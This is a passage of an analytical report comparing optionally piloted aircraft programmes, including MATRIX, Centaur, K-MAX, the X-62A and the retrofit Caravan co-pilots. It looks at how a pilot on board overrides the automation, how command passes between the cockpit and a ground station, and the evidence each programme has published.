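It is unclear how much this standard matters for the current retrofits, because neither Merlin nor Reliable appears to have published a full list of the functions that use machine learning. Merlin's software for understanding controllers very probably uses it, as most modern speech recognition does. Reliable's certification announcements describe precise navigation, flight planning and flight controls, and do not mention machine learning. If only the radio software uses it, having the pilot confirm each change of course beforehand would limit the harm from a misheard instruction.

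### One pilot with a machine co-pilot

According to Reliable Robotics, the two leading causes of fatal accidents in small aircraft are loss of control and flying a working aircraft into the ground. The company argues that precise navigation and continuous automation will reduce both, which is plausible, particularly for a tired pilot flying alone at night. But no accident record yet supports its stronger claim that its system "prevents the leading causes of aviation accidents".

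A study for EASA, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published in 2025, reached a more cautious conclusion about airliners. It examined flights on which one pilot would stay at the controls during cruise while the other rested. It concluded that, with current cockpits, the available evidence could not show that this was as safe as having two pilots on duty. The problems included incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of a colleague's cross-checks. EASA turned to smarter cockpits that might first make two-pilot flights safer.

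Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the European Cockpit Association, oppose reducing airline crews. They argue that a second pilot catches mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and can take over from a sick colleague. They also accuse manufacturers and airlines of putting cost before safety. The EASA study supports much of their argument, though the unions also have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs.

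The dispute looks different for Caravans, because many already fly cargo with one pilot. An added system would give that pilot a cross-check and a way to land after a medical emergency, so the unions' reasons for wanting a second pilot partly support installing it. The risk is that having the system makes the pilot pay less attention.

Suppose small cargo aircraft have ten fatal accidents per million flight hours, six of them from the two causes Reliable wants to address. If the system prevents half of those six, it still improves safety only if its own failures, including confusion between pilot and machine, cause fewer than three fatal accidents per million hours.

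Showing this through flight alone would take about a million hours without an accident caused by the system. Reliable's airline has six Caravans that fly six days a week. If each flew three hours a day, the fleet would need almost 180 years. Even 200 aircraft, roughly the number of systems for which Reliable Robotics reports commitments, would need more than five years. Regulators therefore have to rely heavily on analysis and simulation before approval, and should keep collecting takeover data afterwards.

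The C-130J is a harder case because Merlin aims to eventually fly it with fewer people. The system would have to assist one pilot and do the other's work, which includes detecting when the remaining pilot has misunderstood a mode. A fair test would compare one pilot using Merlin's system with a normal two-pilot crew on the same missions, with the same unexpected faults.

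## Comparison with other optionally piloted aircraft programmes

Military programmes were flying optionally piloted aircraft long before Merlin and Reliable sought approval for their Caravans. The military programmes' purposes range from delivering cargo to testing dogfight software, but the same five questions apply to all of them: what connects the computer to the controls, how a pilot takes over, whose commands prevail in a conflict, how the aircraft changes between crewed and uncrewed flight, and what evidence is public.

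Sikorsky's MATRIX is the most useful comparison. It is also a retrofit, though it replaces the mechanical controls, and it has flown with and without people on board.

### Sikorsky's S-76B trials

Sikorsky tested MATRIX on a modified S-76B commercial helicopter before moving it to the Black Hawk. Army pilots first flew the S-76B in October 2018, at Fort Eustis in Virginia. DARPA reports that one of them, Lieutenant Colonel Carl Ott, directed the helicopter with a tablet he had first tried three days earlier. In an hour, he had it fly low over terrain, avoid wires, choose landing zones, and take off and land in confined areas. On one landing, the helicopter adjusted its path to miss a vehicle.

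Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It’s Not A.I.)* adds that someone who was not a pilot operated the helicopter for almost an hour after 45 minutes of training. The trials are good evidence that MATRIX is easy to command when it is working, but much weaker evidence about takeovers. Ott was a chief of flight test and had rehearsed the mission in a simulator, and experienced test pilots were on board throughout. Neither account mentions a fault that the person with the tablet had to notice.

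According to Breaking Defense, the S-76B's system also kept checking the crew even when they took full manual control, and could take over if they were about to crash. Auto GCAS can likewise intervene while an F-16 pilot is flying by hand. Sikorsky does not appear to have published how an S-76B pilot would interrupt an intervention.

Sikorsky chose deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, because engineers can test it more thoroughly than machine learning. But deterministic software can still surprise pilots, as MCAS did in both 737 MAX crashes.

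### The cockpit switch and the empty Black Hawk

Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk first flew in May 2019. On 5 February 2022, it flew for about 30 minutes at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board. Lockheed Martin's *MATRIX™ Technology* describes how the pilot set the cockpit switch to "zero" and walked away, after which the helicopter ran through its checklist, started its engines and took off. According to DARPA (2026), the test included simulated system failures.

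The switch sets the system for two pilots, one or none. The setting matters most after a fault, because the system can warn a pilot and hand back control, but with nobody on board it has to deal with the fault itself, perhaps by landing early. Sikorsky does not appear to have published how the setting changes the system's response, or what happens if the setting is wrong.

A wrong setting could be dangerous either way. If the crew left the switch at "two", the system might return control to an empty cockpit. If it stayed at "zero" with a pilot on board, the pilot might pull on the stick with no effect. Both cases are inferences. A seat sensor that blocked engine start whenever its reading did not match the switch would be a cheap protection. Changing the setting on the ground also helps, because someone has time to check it.

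Sikorsky and DARPA flew three more demonstrations at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona that October, lasting 2.4 hours in total. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* (2022) describes one in which a Black Hawk was approaching its landing site with a 2,600-pound load on a 40-foot sling. An operator on the ground took control with a radio and tablet, had the helicopter put down the load, and sent it to pick up a simulated casualty, with nobody on board to contradict these commands.

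In later demonstrations, it is harder to tell who could have intervened. AVweb's *U.S. Soldier First to Command Autonomous Black Hawk* reports that in August 2025 a National Guard soldier who was not an aviator commanded the Black Hawk after less than an hour's training and sent cargo 70 nautical miles. The Aviationist notes that pilots may have been on board as a precaution. If they were, the most relevant result for a retrofit co-pilot would be how often they touched the controls, which Lockheed Martin does not appear to have reported.

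### The Army's H-60Mx

In 2024, DARPA awarded Sikorsky $6 million to install MATRIX on an experimental Army Black Hawk. ASDNews' *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite on US Army's UH-60MX* reports that the Army and Sikorsky jointly installed fly-by-wire controls, then added the autonomy system in 2025. The Army received the helicopter, which it calls the H-60Mx, on 19 March 2026.

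Army test pilots and engineers were due to begin their own trials in the following months. The U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) lists the aims as checking how well people can control the helicopter from the ground, how it performs missions on its own, and how the technology can keep soldiers safer. None of these aims specifically concerns how an onboard pilot overrides the system, although the third is broad enough to include it. The Army did not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

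The kit also lets other companies add software and sensors. This will make the kit easier to improve, but each addition could change how the helicopter responds to a familiar command, so the Army would need to repeat some of its tests with pilots as well as check the new code.

Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) reports that by April 2026 MATRIX had logged more than 1,000 flight hours and 500 demonstrations on over 20 kinds of aircraft, and that more than 100 people had trained to operate it. The Black Hawk alone had passed 700 hours by August 2025, so most of the other types have probably flown very little with MATRIX. The company does not separate crewed from uncrewed hours or say how often a pilot took over.

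### Centaur: three configurations

Aurora's Centaur is a Diamond DA42, the same light twin that Aurora later used to demonstrate an automated landing. According to FlightGlobal, Aurora added its own management computers, a Rockwell Collins flight control computer, sensors and actuators.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Optionally-Piloted Aircraft (OPA)* describes three configurations. The aircraft can fly with a pilot at the controls, with no one aboard, or in a hybrid configuration, in which operators on the ground control it while a safety pilot watches for other aircraft and can take over in an emergency. MilitaryLeak's *Aurora’s Optionally Piloted Centaur Aircraft Revolutionizes In-Air Testing* (2024) reports a flight in which one engineer operated the aircraft from a remote centre, another operated its payload, and the safety pilot monitored the system. This is the closest parallel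 to the arrangement Reliable appears to be using at Albuquerque. Aurora does not appear to have published how the safety pilot takes control.

Two people need up to four hours to convert Centaur between crewed and uncrewed flight, whereas a Black Hawk pilot makes the change by turning a switch. The slow conversion is inconvenient, but it can't happen by accident, and it gives the ground crew an obvious time to inspect the aircraft.

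Carrying a crew let Aurora fly Centaur from Virginia to Switzerland through ordinary airspace without first getting every country on the route to accept an uncrewed aircraft. According to sUAS News' *OPV DA42 preparing for flight trials* (2010), Aurora intended to keep the DA42's normal certification for crewed flights and use an experimental certificate for uncrewed ones.

### Little Bird and K-MAX

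A manufacturer may still use safety pilots after it has flown an aircraft uncrewed. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird was a converted MD 530F, a light single-turbine helicopter. Boeing flew it with a safety pilot from 2004, and in 2006 it completed a 20-minute programmed flight at Yuma with nobody on board. Boeing put safety pilots back in the cockpit for harder tests in 2012, when the helicopter took off from and landed on a moving ship off Florida. Reliable has probably followed a similar path, from a Caravan with nobody on board at a quiet airport in 2023 to a busier airport with a safety pilot in 2026.

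Kaman's K-MAX has the longest record in operational service. It is a single-seat helicopter built to carry loads on a hook, and Lockheed Martin supplied the autonomy system. The US Marine Corps flew two without pilots in Afghanistan between December 2011 and May 2014, carrying about 4.5 million pounds of cargo.

An optionally piloted K-MAX helicopter crashed on 5 June 2013 while flying itself to a programmed point to deliver a load of about 2,000 pounds. The operators had planned for a headwind, but the helicopter met a tailwind as it descended. It began to turn into the wind and the load started to swing, and the two movements made each other worse until the helicopter hit the ground. The Marine Corps investigation concluded that the operators could have prevented the crash by intervening early enough, and that an updated weather report could have helped them avoid the situation.

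Early intervention is hard when the first signs are ambiguous. A load on a 50-foot line takes about eight seconds to swing back and forth, so an operator who watches two full swings to see whether they are growing waits about 16 seconds. A pilot on board might have felt the load tugging at the helicopter sooner, but would also have been exposed to the crash.

The accident provides evidence about remote operators rather than cockpit controls, but the operators faced a choice similar to a safety pilot's on an approach. The system was following its programme as the conditions the programme relied on stopped holding, and the operators had the authority to stop it but did not do so in time.

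### The X-62A's safety pilots

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. It always carries pilots, so it is not strictly an optionally piloted aircraft, but it has the clearest arrangement for overruling the computer.

The X-62A, a modified F-16, keeps the F-16's flight control system, and its experimental software sends commands through a separate simulation system. A safety pilot can disconnect the simulation system and fly the aircraft as an ordinary F-16. The system also disconnects itself if the aircraft exceeds preset limits. In September 2023, machine-learning software flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A's pilots had a switch to disable the software but did not need it.

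Over 21 flights leading up to those dogfights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The software changed too quickly for safety pilots to learn its behaviour in any depth. They could still rely on the underlying F-16, which was the same each time they took back control.

A maker of a retrofit co-pilot could copy this on a Caravan. Disconnecting the servos would return the pilot to the original cables, regardless of software changes. The pilot might still have to correct the trim, and the safety pilots' record would not carry over to cargo pilots, who might go years without seeing a fault.

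### SkyCourier UX: removing the cockpit

In September 2026, Textron, which makes Cessna aircraft, and Merlin presented a concept for a military version of the SkyCourier, a twin-engine cargo aeroplane. *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the SkyCourier UX would use Merlin's autonomy system and carry about 6,000 pounds. One proposed version would replace the cockpit with cargo space and a large opening in the nose.

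With nobody on board, this version would avoid the problems of a shared cockpit, as a drone does. But there would also be nobody to notice a burning smell, see a truck that the sensors missed, or take back control at 200 feet as a last resort. Remote operators could still misunderstand the system's modes.

Sikorsky's U-Hawk, a Black Hawk without a cockpit, shows the commercial appeal of removing the cockpit. According to The Aviationist, it has 25 percent more cargo space than a conventional UH-60L. The SkyCourier UX is at a much earlier stage of development. Merlin plans engineering studies, including some on optionally piloted operations, and the companies have announced no flight tests or production. A version without a cockpit would also lose Centaur's advantage of being able to fly with a crew where the rules or the weather require one.

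### When the cockpit and the ground can both command

A safety pilot and a remote pilot can give conflicting commands even if the autonomy system works perfectly. Suppose a Caravan is level at 3,000 feet. The safety pilot sees another aircraft ahead and commands a climb. Two seconds later the remote pilot, who cannot see the traffic, commands a descent that air traffic control requested.

If the latest command takes priority, the Caravan descends towards the traffic. If the safety pilot on board always takes priority, it climbs, but the designer still has to decide what happens to the remote pilot's command to descend. Storing that command and carrying it out once the safety pilot lets go would only delay the conflict by a few seconds. It would be safer to discard the command and tell the remote pilot that it was discarded.

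The radio link adds delay. If pictures and data take one second to reach the ground and a command takes one second to return, an aircraft flying at 120 knots travels about 400 feet before it can respond to an event, even if the operator on the ground reacts instantly. This delay is a good reason to give priority to the person on board, who is also at greater risk.

Another option is to divide authority by task. In the 2018 S-76B trials, a loadmaster on the ground could direct the helicopter during simulated pickups, and the computer mediated between the loadmaster and the person on board. The loadmaster might reasonably choose where in a field to put the load, while the pilot chooses whether to land. Breaking Defense does not give the rules the computer used.

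A safety pilot and a remote pilot may each believe the other has control, because they may have only a display to show who does. Pilots in a shared cockpit pass control with a short spoken exchange and can see each other's hands.

| Safety pilot believes that command is | Remote pilot believes that command is | What happens when someone needs to act |
|---|---|---|
| On board | On board | The safety pilot acts |
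| On board | On the ground | Both act, perhaps in opposite directions |
| On the ground | On board | Neither acts |
| On the ground | On the ground | The remote pilot acts |

Confusion over who is flying is hardest to detect when two people each leave the flying to the other, because the autonomy system goes on flying normally. They may not find out until something goes wrong, whereas they would probably notice conflicting heading commands within seconds. Even if they agree on whose commands the aircraft will accept, they may both be wrong.

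Handing over command by radio needs care because messages can get lost. When the remote pilot gives up command, the aircraft's confirmation may not arrive. The ground station could acknowledge the confirmation, but that message may be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree on who has command.

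The practical solution is to keep one record on board the aircraft of who has command, and to change it only when the new holder accepts. Both displays should show that record. If the link drops, the ground display should show that command is unknown instead of the last value it received.

In September 2026, Airbus tested transfers of control between two ground teams on its uncrewed version of the UH-72, a light military helicopter. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement, reports that a team more than 20 kilometres away took control with a tablet, commanded several manoeuvres and passed control back. The announcement does not describe the sequence of messages or any test in which a transfer failed partway through.

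A transfer can also go wrong when both sides know who has control. In April 2006, a remote pilot flying a Predator B drone for US border authorities had trouble with one control console and switched to the one beside it. A lever on the second console was in the position that cut off fuel, because it was also used to adjust the camera. The engine stopped, and the drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. American investigators attributed the accident mainly to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, which called for matching the controls on the two consoles before switching. A retrofit system could prevent the same mistake by blocking a transfer until the settings on both sides match.

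Near Earth Autonomy's retrofit Black Hawk, the RUC-60, is meant to work without a crew on board, a remote pilot or a continuous data link, according to Honeywell (2025), a partner in the programme. This is useful in a war zone, where an enemy may jam the radio. Operating without a continuous link also makes the last command before the link fails more important. In tests in November 2026, operators told the helicopter to hold its position from more than 45 nautical miles away, Ryan reports. If the link had failed then, the helicopter would have needed a rule for how long to wait and whether to continue to its destination or return to base.

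If the link is lost with a safety pilot on board, only that pilot can command the aircraft, which makes it easier to understand in one way. But the pilot has to know that the link has gone, what the remote pilot last commanded, and whether anyone is still talking to air traffic control. The remote pilot should not regain authority automatically when the link returns, because a command entered during the outage could turn the aircraft just as the safety pilot has settled on another plan.

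For a civil Caravan, the best rule is probably that one physical action by the safety pilot cuts out both the computer and the remote pilot, and that neither can resume without the safety pilot's consent. If the safety pilot has passed out, command could instead move to the ground after warnings and a delay like Autoland's.

### The programmes side by side

In the table, "unpublished" means the maker's public descriptions do not include the detail. Several entries for the retrofit co-pilots combine a company's statements with inferences from patents.

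| Programme | What connects the computer to the controls | How a pilot on board takes over | Who prevails in a conflict | Change to uncrewed flight | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRIX Black Hawk | Fly-by-wire in place of mechanical controls | Through the stick, with an effect that depends on the mode | Unpublished | Cockpit switch | Uncrewed flights since 2022; company totals; no Army results |
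| Centaur | Added computers and actuators | Method unpublished | Unpublished | Up to four hours' work | Crewed, uncrewed and hybrid flights |
| Little Bird | Actuators added to the existing controls | Method unpublished | Unpublished | Procedure unpublished | Uncrewed flight in 2006; ship landings in 2012 |
| K-MAX | Actuators added to the existing controls | Method unpublished | Unpublished | Procedure unpublished | More than two years of cargo service; one accident investigation |
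| X-62A | Simulation system feeding the F-16's fly-by-wire controls | Switch, or automatic disconnection at set limits | Safety pilot | Always crewed | Dogfights in 2023 with no use of the switch |
| SkyCourier UX | Unpublished | Not possible without a cockpit | Unpublished | Designed for uncrewed flight | Concept only |
| Aurora's robot | Robot arm on the pilot's own controls | Pushes against the robot or redirects it; force unpublished | Unpublished | Not its purpose | Demonstrations |
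| Merlin's Caravan | Servos, almost certainly on the existing cables | Unpublished | Unpublished | Planned for a later stage | 66 hours with the system on in Alaska, including takeovers |
| Reliable's Caravan | Motors on the existing cables | Unpublished | Unpublished | Needs a second certificate for civil use | Empty flight in 2023; airport flights in 2026 |
| Joby's Caravan | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Distances flown in exercises; 3,199 miles in 2026 with no pilot inputs |
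| Skyryse's R66 | Fly-by-wire in place of mechanical controls | Through the stick; rules unpublished | Unpublished | First product is crewed | FAA's proposed conditions |
| Ribbit's Challenger | Added autonomy system; details unpublished | Disengage switch, then ordinary controls | Pilot, after disengaging | Tests had a safety pilot | Study of about 200 hours |

The makers of the newer systems publish distances and flight hours much more readily than counts of pilot takeovers. Joby's autonomous Caravans flew more than 6,600 miles in two Air Force exercises in 2024 and more than 7,300 in the Pacific in 2025, according to Ryan. Those distances are good evidence of endurance, but they don't measure how often pilots intervened.

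Some of the differences come from retrofitting. The Caravan systems keep the original cables, which provide a mechanical fallback but also create a risk of conflict. Other retrofits, such as MATRIX and Skyryse's system, replace the mechanical controls but must still work in a cockpit, and often across a fleet, that predates them.

Some programmes remove the pilot altogether because of the aircraft's mission. Merlin's software flies Caravans that have cockpits and would fly a SkyCourier that may not, and Sikorsky has developed both a Black Hawk with a cockpit and the U-Hawk without one. The technology in each pair is similar, but the aircraft without a cockpit is for places where an army would rather not send a crew. The X-62A has such a clear way to disengage the software because its purpose is to fly software that may fail. On a civil cargo flight, the pilot is there partly because the rules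 require one and partly because the system may need help, so the maker has to design for a person who is seldom needed but must still be able to override the system.
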